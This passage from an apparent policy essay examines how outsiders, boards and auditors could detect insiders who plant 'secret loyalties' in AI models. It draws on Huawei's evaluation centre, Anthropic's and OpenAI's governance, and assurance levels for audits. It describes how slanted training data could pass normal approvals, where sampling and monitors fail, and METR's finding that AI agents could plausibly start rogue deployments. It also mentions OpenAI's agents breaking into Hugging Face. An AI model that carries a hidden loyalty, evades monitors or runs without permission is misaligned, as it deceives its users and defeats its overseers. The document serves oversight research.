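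As far as the board's later account shows, the centre had not matched any binaries by 2016 either, but the board was satisfied anyway. The board later also complained of poor code, outdated components and too many versions of the same product. In 2019, for example, four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The board probably lost confidence mainly because the centre kept finding more problems. The board's earlier confidence now looks too high, which is a reason to ask any outside inspector exactly what it has verified.

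Matching the binaries did not make the products secure. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes progress on matching during 2020, but no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected. When a binary matches, reviewers know they have read the right code, but they still have to judge its quality.

The centre was also useful before it could match many binaries. In 2019 it found critical vulnerabilities in equipment that connects customers to the network, and the NCSC required Huawei to fix them. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. Outside inspectors can therefore find faults in the products of a company with poor internal controls, but they have much more difficulty showing that there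 are no others.

An inspector that needs a company to keep renewing its authority is poor protection against that company's leaders, and the centre had this weakness. Its managing director controlled its finances, recruitment and purchasing under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter in force during 2020 expired on 20 December, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Ernst & Young noticed the delay in its annual audit of the centre's independence, but the Board still judged the arrangements robust. Nothing suggests that Huawei took advantage of the lapse.

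AI auditors would find one part of this work easier. The weights they examine can be the same file that the company's servers load, so they can compare hashes without rebuilding anything, provided the company can prove which file its servers are using. Checking the connection between the training data and the weights is much harder. The centre's engineers could read a program's source code to see what it does, and rebuild the program from it. An AI auditor can't tell how a model will behave by reading its training data, or reproduce exactly the same weights by repeating the training.

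The centre was also looking for problems that are probably easier to recognise than a secret loyalty. It mostly found ordinary programming errors that many kinds of attacker could exploit, and the NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Engineers can recognise such errors without knowing who might benefit. A secret loyalty may consist of reasonable-looking advice that happens to favour someone, so an auditor with the same skill and access would probably find less.

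Finally, Britain was inspecting a foreign supplier and had every reason to want the truth. A government that inspects an AI company in its own country may have mixed motives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours an AI company, but no such incentive to look for hidden objectives that favour itself. Government inspection therefore protects people against the company's leaders, but not necessarily against the government.

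### Must a company finish its controls first?

A relying party may need evidence from internal controls before it can justifiably believe a claim. Work on internal controls and outside assurance can still begin on the same day, and there are good reasons to start building the institutions that will check a company's controls before those controls are finished.

One reason is that controls run by a company's leadership could make the leadership more powerful. Restricting who can see the training data makes it harder for employees to tamper with it, but also leaves fewer people who could notice tampering by the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues warn that chief executives could use security as a reason to demand exclusive access to the most capable systems. In the numerical example, suppose controls reduced the risk from employees from 5% to 0.1% but raised the risk from the chief executive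 from 2% to 7%. The customer would then face a 7.1% chance of tampering, slightly more than the 7% without controls.

A company can avoid much of this danger by designing its controls to bind its leaders from the start. For example, once engineers have built a tamper-evident log, sending its hashes to someone outside the company takes little more work than sending them to a colleague. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have reason to accept such limits before they know who will end up in control. They also think that safeguards will be harder to remove later if the company implements them efficiently and argues for them convincingly.

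This answer is less complete for restricting access. A company could let many employees read the training data and only a few change it, which would preserve potential witnesses. But wide read access would also make the data easier to steal, so the company would have to accept some risk to confidentiality in return for better protection against its own leaders.

Outside institutions also take years to build. Huawei's evaluation centre opened in 2010 and got its oversight board in 2014, but by 2018 only one product had a matched binary, according to the board's reports. New staff typically waited six months for security clearance. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help someone stage a coup, and conclude that preparation has to start now. If they are even roughly right about the danger, outsiders can't wait to start recruiting until a company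 has spent five years on its own controls. Future auditors can train, obtain clearances and agree what records they will need while the company is still building its logs, though they can't reach a favourable conclusion until the logs exist.

Outside pressure may even prompt companies to build internal controls. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that AI companies have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but doubt that market incentives alone will lead to enough research and engineering. Huawei's record partly supports them. The company promised the full source code only after Britain had been inspecting its products for six years, and made most progress on matching binaries after the board had lowered its level of assurance. In that case, outsiders demanded evidence before the company improved its controls, and better evidence followed.

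Controls that a company builds to satisfy an inspector may cover only what the inspector looks at. The HCSEC Oversight Board found that Huawei fixed specific problems when told to, but saw no evidence that it had changed its general approach. An AI company could similarly keep excellent records for a model that it sells to a government and poor ones for the internal models that helped to train it. An outsider should ask whether the company's own security team relies on the same kind of records for its other models. If it does, the company has its own reasons to keep them accurate, at least where they track what employees do.

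Some outside checks need no internal controls. An employee who sees tampering can report it even if the company keeps no log, and a government can buy models from several companies and compare their answers. Such checks can reveal tampering or limit the damage, but they give only weak evidence that none has occurred. Tampering may go unreported because nobody saw it, and several models may agree because someone has tampered with all of them.

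Checks of this kind can still make tampering less likely. According to the essay *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer*, a person who might insert a secret loyalty has a career, a reputation and freedom to lose, and won't try if the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. A government that buys from a company with poor controls should want these checks as soon as possible, since they reduce its risk even before the company improves its controls.

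If anything has to be in place first, it is the record of changes. An auditor who starts work in 2028 can examine a log from 2026 only if the company kept one. Companies use each model to help build the next, so a gap in this year's records will also limit what anyone can establish about later models.

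## What can boards and long-term benefit trusts check?

A log that exposes tampering by a chief executive is useful only if it reaches someone who can act against them. In most companies that is the board of directors. Anthropic also has a trust that elects most of its directors, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. These bodies have the formal power to replace the people who run the company. But they get most of their information from those people, and none of them appears to have said publicly that it receives evidence about tampering.

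An oversight body can check a company's leaders only if it gets information that doesn't pass through management, has the authority to stop a release or dismiss an executive, and can use that authority in practice. Directors who hear only from the chief executive won't know when to use their powers. Even directors with good evidence and full legal powers may back down if most of the staff would leave with the person they dismiss.

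### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. This allows its directors to weigh stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The law permits directors to put the mission first but gives them little reason to, so Anthropic created the trust to give them one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success.

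Anthropic's trust had four members and one empty seat in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed him. So the chief executive does not formally choose the people who oversee the board.

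The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To do that, it would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with people who would agree.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held the company's seven board seats shortly before it sold shares to the public. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May, so for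 about five months the trust's directors had three of the six votes. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, and a tied vote on his own dismissal would presumably have left him in office.

The share offering changed Anthropic's governance structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in that company for 90 days. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November.

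The trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that the trust elects only three of seven directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics expects the founders to control this committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq's rules normally require the committee's members to be independent, but they exempt Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

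Anthropic writes in its filing that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the majority, which allows for such a condition. If Head Topics is right, someone the founders' committee had accepted would hold the deciding vote on a divided board, and the trustees could not replace that person on their own during a dispute.

### What the trust hears about, and who can change it

According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. This gives the trust time to object through its directors. But tampering doesn't involve any transfer, so the advance notice wouldn't reveal it.

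Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has been another source of information. Under version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could go ahead with a model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Version 3, in force since February 2026, centres on Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

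Trustees and directors can learn a lot from such documents, but management writes them, and they cover dangers other than insider tampering. A trustee who read all of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 would still not know whether an engineer or an executive had tampered with the model.

Stockholders cannot simply vote to abolish the trust. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let stockholders override the trust, and the trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust agreement, which contains the exact terms, had not been published when loops wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing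 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic has created a class of employee stock that carries votes on only a few matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust.

Critics object to the secrecy, the founders' power and the choice of trustees. Loops calls for Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company as long as they stay, and sees the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Head Topics quotes law professor Stavros Gadinis, who doubts that the trust can hold the company to account on safety beyond a certain point.

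Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters, but responds to some of this in its filing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company describes the trustees as experts in fields including AI safety and national security, and the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic wants the structure to keep some flexibility in case circumstances change.

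These replies are fairly persuasive if the danger is that investors will push the company to neglect its mission, but they don't help a customer who fears the founders. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens any financial motive for tampering, but a secret loyalty could also serve a leader who wanted political power. Dividing the founders' votes among seven people offers some protection against a chief executive acting alone, because the other six could withdraw their support. But they would first have to find out what the chief executive had done, and the seven have worked closely together for years.

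The board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, is probably the right body at Anthropic to receive evidence about tampering. Neither member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a drug company, and inspectors in that industry routinely check companies' manufacturing records.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation and still controls the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, after agreeing on conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders'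 financial interests.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards and stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's trust has less direct power because it can only act through directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI agreed to the conditions. The chair sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's. The chair can still attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, plus anything further on safety and security.

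OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance. A promise to a state official is harder to withdraw quietly than a company policy, which management can change with the board's approval.

The main weakness is that the overseers are mostly the same people they oversee. When OpenAI reorganised, nearly all the foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. The conditions required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the corporation's board. The committee also relies largely on the company for information. It can stop a release, which would be very useful if it had evidence that someone had tampered with a model, but the conditions don't require anyone to look for such evidence.

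Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a useful comparison because it has a dominant founder and no foundation or trust above its board. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive, whereas Anthropic's founders have to vote. SpaceX's directors have legal duties and can ask questions. But to find out whether Musk ordered the changes to Grok's prompt in 2025, they would have had to ask people who worked for him, and a director who pressed too hard could expect to lose their seat.

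A founder who doesn't fear investors can spend heavily on security, which may protect customers from engineers and spies, but protection from the founder has to come from outside. For years Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, resisted stockholders' attempts to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Stockholders who can't outvote a founder can draw attention to a problem, but may have to wait for someone else to force a change.

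### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board belonged to the nonprofit and could dismiss him without investors' permission, so its legal authority was about as strong as a board's can be.

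More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial reason to support him, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whichever account is fairer,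 the old directors didn't give the staff specific evidence that might have changed their minds.

Directors who discovered a secret loyalty might do better, because employees would be less likely to support a chief executive if they could see records showing that the chief executive had secretly made their model serve someone else. But the evidence may be less clear. In the drone example, the records were in order and the chief executive had an innocent explanation that most employees would probably believe. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic employees who sided with the founders could defeat the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

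A board can prepare for this by deciding in advance who would run the company and by instructing the security team to preserve the logs and withdraw an executive's access at the moment of dismissal, before the executive can destroy evidence. It also needs milder options, since directors whose only other choice is to dismiss the chief executive will usually do nothing. Delaying a release for two weeks while someone examines the training data, for example, is much easier to defend to the staff than a dismissal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power to order such a delay.

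### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, NDTV published a Reuters report that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified those tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

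Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some directors later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He has said that sharing the memo with the board was a major reason, while OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees thinking of writing to a director would have noticed that he was dismissed after doing so.

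OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and has one of the most frequently attacked systems in the world. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

In this case, information reached the board without passing through management. The public doesn't know what the directors did with it, and some of them may have pressed for improvements in private. The sources are anonymous, and some are disappointed former employees. They were worried about outsiders stealing information, not about insiders altering a model. Still, if serious weaknesses persisted for years after staff had described them to directors, informing the board was not enough to get them fixed.

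One likely reason is that a director who hears from an employee that the controls are lax and from the chief executive that they are strong cannot tell who is right without sending someone to check. Warnings to individual directors are also lost when those directors leave, and all but one of the independent directors of early November 2023 had left the board by the end of that month. A written report to the whole board would have remained available to their successors.

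### A board's own inspectors

An internal audit function is an established way for the boards of banks and listed companies to get their own evidence. It is a team that examines whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss how an AI company could set one up. They consider catastrophic risks in general, so some of their trade-offs look different when the danger is tampering.

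Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels: the model itself; the technical systems around it, such as access controls and logs; and the company's governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can override them. They think examining the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it is also the most expensive, and its findings go out of date the fastest. The case for starting with the systems is even stronger for tampering, because tests of a finished model often miss secret loyalties.

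Governance is the cheapest thing to examine, since the work is mostly interviews and reading documents, but an auditor can easily be misled. Equifax, a US credit agency, had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet attackers got in through a known flaw that it had failed to repair. An auditor should therefore read the policy that requires a log and also make a harmless unauthorised change to see whether the log records it.

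The audit team can consist of employees, outside contractors or both. Employees know the company and can examine sensitive material without taking it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they assess their own company impartially. Those from technical teams may also have to audit controls they recently designed, unless the company imposes a waiting period. Contractors look more independent, though some also sell consultancy to the companies they audit. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

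Relying on specialists is sensible as long as they see the evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that when the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets and may be adequate if the company is honest and has merely overlooked something, but it is of little use if the person supplying the answers wants to deceive the auditor.

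The chief audit executive also needs protection from the chief executive. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could set the audit executive's pay and budget, and only they should be able to dismiss the audit executive. Reporting to the full board would not be enough, because the company's president chairs it.

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Frontier AI companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so three more models could come out before the next annual audit. Full audits every quarter would take up a lot of engineers' time. For tampering, a mixture would probably work best:

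- Software continuously compares the training data, code and weights with the log of approved changes.
- Auditors examine the exceptions and a sample of the final training data before each major release.
- Once a year, they review who can override the controls and whether anyone has.

Gomez and colleagues also describe quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, for unexpected problems. That is fast enough to investigate a suspicion about a model already in use, but a board that wanted the answer before a release would have to be willing to delay the release.

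The last choice is what auditors may see. Organisation charts and written procedures reveal little, while interviews, logs and code reveal much more but increase the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues list ways to limit that risk, including different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms and access that expires. To detect tampering, auditors must be able to read the logs and the training data, but they should not be able to change either, because that would add to the number of people who could tamper with the model.

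In the drone example, an internal auditor who sampled the final training data might notice that the two people who had approved the procurement examples reported to the same manager. The auditor might then ask where the examples had come from. If the manager said the chief executive had requested them, the auditor could go straight to the board's safety committee, whereas an engineer would have to raise the matter with the manager. The auditor might still miss the examples or accept a bad explanation. But the chief executive would now need the auditor to cooperate or remain unaware, and the auditor's career doesn't depend on the chief executive.

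### What a minimum report should contain

Boards and trusts already receive much general information about safety and security. A report about tampering could be short and consist mostly of numbers that good internal controls produce anyway. The following would be a reasonable minimum before each major release.

| The report states | The directors should ask questions if |
|---|---|
| **Which model it covers**, with the hash of the approved weights | any server loads different weights, or the auditors could not check it |
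| **How many changes lacked independent approval**, across the data, code, rewards, written rules and filters | there were any |
| **Each override by an executive**, and executives' use of helpful-only models | one person appears repeatedly, or a reason does not fit the change |
| **Gaps in the log** | the company used more computing than the logged work explains |
| **Refusals and complaints** by reviewers and other staff | a change went through after the first reviewer refused it |
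| **Results of planted tests**, in which auditors submit harmful changes on purpose | reviewers or monitors missed any |
| **What the auditors asked for and did not get** | management refused or delayed a request |

Directors need to know how many harmful changes the auditors planted to test the reviewers. If the reviewers caught all 20 planted changes, they might still miss up to 14% of similar changes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching all 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Both limits apply only to changes like the planted ones, and a clever insider's change would be subtler.

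Most of these questions don't require a background in machine learning. Bernanke can ask why an executive overrode a reviewer without understanding reinforcement learning. But trustees would need expert advisers, not chosen by the company, to judge whether a set of training examples is slanted.

Every recipient should get the report at the same time and in the same form, without management editing it first. At Anthropic the recipients would be the safety and risk committee and the trust. At OpenAI they would be the members of the Safety and Security Committee, including those who don't sit on the corporation's board. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for a board committee, which could receive the same report. If only Anthropic's board received the report, the trust couldn't tell whether the directors it had elected were ignoring bad news.

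Reports like this could give directors good reason to believe that no employee had tampered with a model, and at least some reason to believe that the chief executive had not. A foreign ministry would still have to rely on the directors' account of the reports, unless an outside auditor had seen the same evidence.

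## What can an independent auditor establish?

A foreign ministry that fears a company's leadership needs someone outside the company to look at the evidence. An auditor might test the model, examine the company's controls or work inside the company for months. Testing takes little more than a customer account, but a clean result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and a suspicious result doesn't show who is responsible.

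An auditor who examines the controls can check whether a second person approved every change to the training data, and whether the log has gaps. In the drone example, that could expose an engineer who slipped in slanted examples after the company had approved the data, but not a chief executive whose examples went through the usual approvals. An auditor who works inside the company has a better chance of exposing the chief executive, because they can read what staff wrote to one another about the examples and question the manager about who wanted them.

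Most outside assessments are still the most superficial kind. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most relied on public information and publicly available products.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how confident an auditor is and what the auditor had to assume. The levels cover many kinds of risk, including criminal misuse and theft. To judge how useful they are against insiders, we can apply them to the claim that nobody made a secret or unauthorised change to a given model. The claim covers secret changes as well as unauthorised ones because a chief executive can authorise almost any change.

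A limited-assurance audit (AAL-1) takes a few weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system, can switch off its safety filters, interviews a few key staff and receives a small amount of internal information. The auditor gets only the company's written statements about training and largely takes them at face value. Brundage and colleagues state that such an audit can't detect any intentional concealment. It might find a poorly hidden loyalty by luck, but it provides almost no evidence beyond the company's own assurance that nobody tampered with the system.

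A moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) takes months. The auditor has partial access to the model's internal workings, reads samples of the training data and logs, sees how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks statistically that customers are using the model under examination. Because the conclusions rest mainly on what the auditor has seen, the audit can expose sloppy practice and selective reporting. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

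Random sampling is much better at catching staff who repeatedly evade review than a careful insider who does it once. Suppose a company made 10,000 changes to a model's data and code, and an auditor examines 500 at random. If staff evaded proper review 40 times, the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding at least one case. If one engineer did it once, the chance is 5%. Software can check all 10,000 changes for a missing signature, but only a person, or a very good AI monitor, can judge whether a signed change was honest.

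High assurance (AAL-3) requires the lead auditor to stay for years, with authority to examine any system or decision. The auditor can read the weights, the training data and internal messages about safety, and can use cryptographic records of computing power to look for training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. This should reveal most concealment, but it could fail if several parties collude or someone has compromised the monitoring. Records of computing power are less useful for detecting secret loyalties than secret models, because adding a few hundred examples to a disclosed training run uses almost no extra computing power.

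At very high assurance (AAL-4), auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They rely on tamper-evident logs that run on software mathematically proved to be correct. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty and expect it to reveal even fairly small hidden training runs.

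The table shows how much protection a clean audit would give someone relying on the claim. Brundage and colleagues don't rate insiders separately, so the entries are judgements based on what they expect each level to detect.

| Tamperer | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee, including one recruited by a foreign state** | Almost none | Some | Strong | Strong |
| **Small group that controls the pipeline** | Almost none | Little | Some | Strong |
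| **Chief executive** | Almost none | Little | Some | Strong |
| **Company as a whole** | None | None | Some | Strong |
| **Government that leans on the company** | None | None | Little | Some, if auditors from other countries take part |
| **AI agents** | Almost none | Little | Some | Strong |

"Strong" here still falls some way short of certain. Auditors at AAL-4 could show that the record of changes is complete and unaltered, but they would still have to recognise slanted procurement advice when they read it. The entry for governments is low because Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits would probably need a government's involvement. A foreign ministry suspicious of that government would want some of the auditors to be from its own country.

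An auditor who assesses one model correctly can also misjudge the company as a whole. For example, the auditor may examine the most visible system and miss a riskier one elsewhere, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. For tampering, the riskier system may be an internal model that writes training data for the public model's successor. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the public model has learned little about that successor.

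Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They very tentatively put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least once the methods exist.

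The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 is a sensible goal if the main worry is carelessness, but it would give little assurance to a customer who fears the chief executive. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably get more work if companies took the advice. But these contributors are also among the few people who have tried this work, and they are frank about what the lower levels miss.

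### What companies have let outsiders see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the broadest outside assessment so far, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months.

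The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left without explanation before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. On the scale above, the exercise probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since METR ran its own tests but relied on the companies for much of its information about internal use. METR was also looking for agents that act on their own, and didn't try to find out whether a person had made them loyal to someone.

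Some of METR's other work is closer to an audit of controls. According to METR's list of updates, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had also found vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. An insider could use such weaknesses to hide what an agent was doing to the training data. These short exercises can therefore be quite valuable against insiders, though they can't show that nobody exploited the weaknesses earlier.

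Lack of time has severely limited what auditors can establish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have another reason to be cautious about relying on AI agents, because a model from the company under investigation might have the same loyalty and overlook the evidence.

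In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House with a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic embedded outside evaluators before OpenAI did. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for three of these teams are public in some detail, partly through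 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **What they can see** | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records of training | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
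| **Whom they can ask** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **What they can publish** | Findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI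 replied that there are no standards for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The missing messages would matter a great deal in a search for tampering. In the drone example, the log and the approvals were in order, and the best evidence against the chief executive would probably have been a message asking a manager to add the examples. METR's team at Anthropic might see such a message if the chief executive was careless enough to write it on a company system, but the teams at OpenAI would learn of it only if someone told them.

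Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an engineer who notices something odd in the training data now has reason to wonder whether it is safe to tell an evaluator.

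None of the assessments announced so far has the stated aim of finding out whether someone tampered with a model. Apollo Research will look at whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, Transluce at whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, and METR at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has a broader role at Anthropic, where it can report on risks, incidents and the company's practices, so it could presumably cover tampering. The other auditors could check for tampering with little extra work. Apollo Research, for example, will already have training data and records of interventions in training, which are much of what an auditor would need to look for an insider's changes.

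The small number of auditors is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people could still audit one narrow claim about one model fairly well, particularly if software had already compared the data with the approvals and left them only the exceptions to check.

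### Who chooses, pays and edits?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors. Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to reject the people most likely to find problems, and outsiders might never learn who was rejected.

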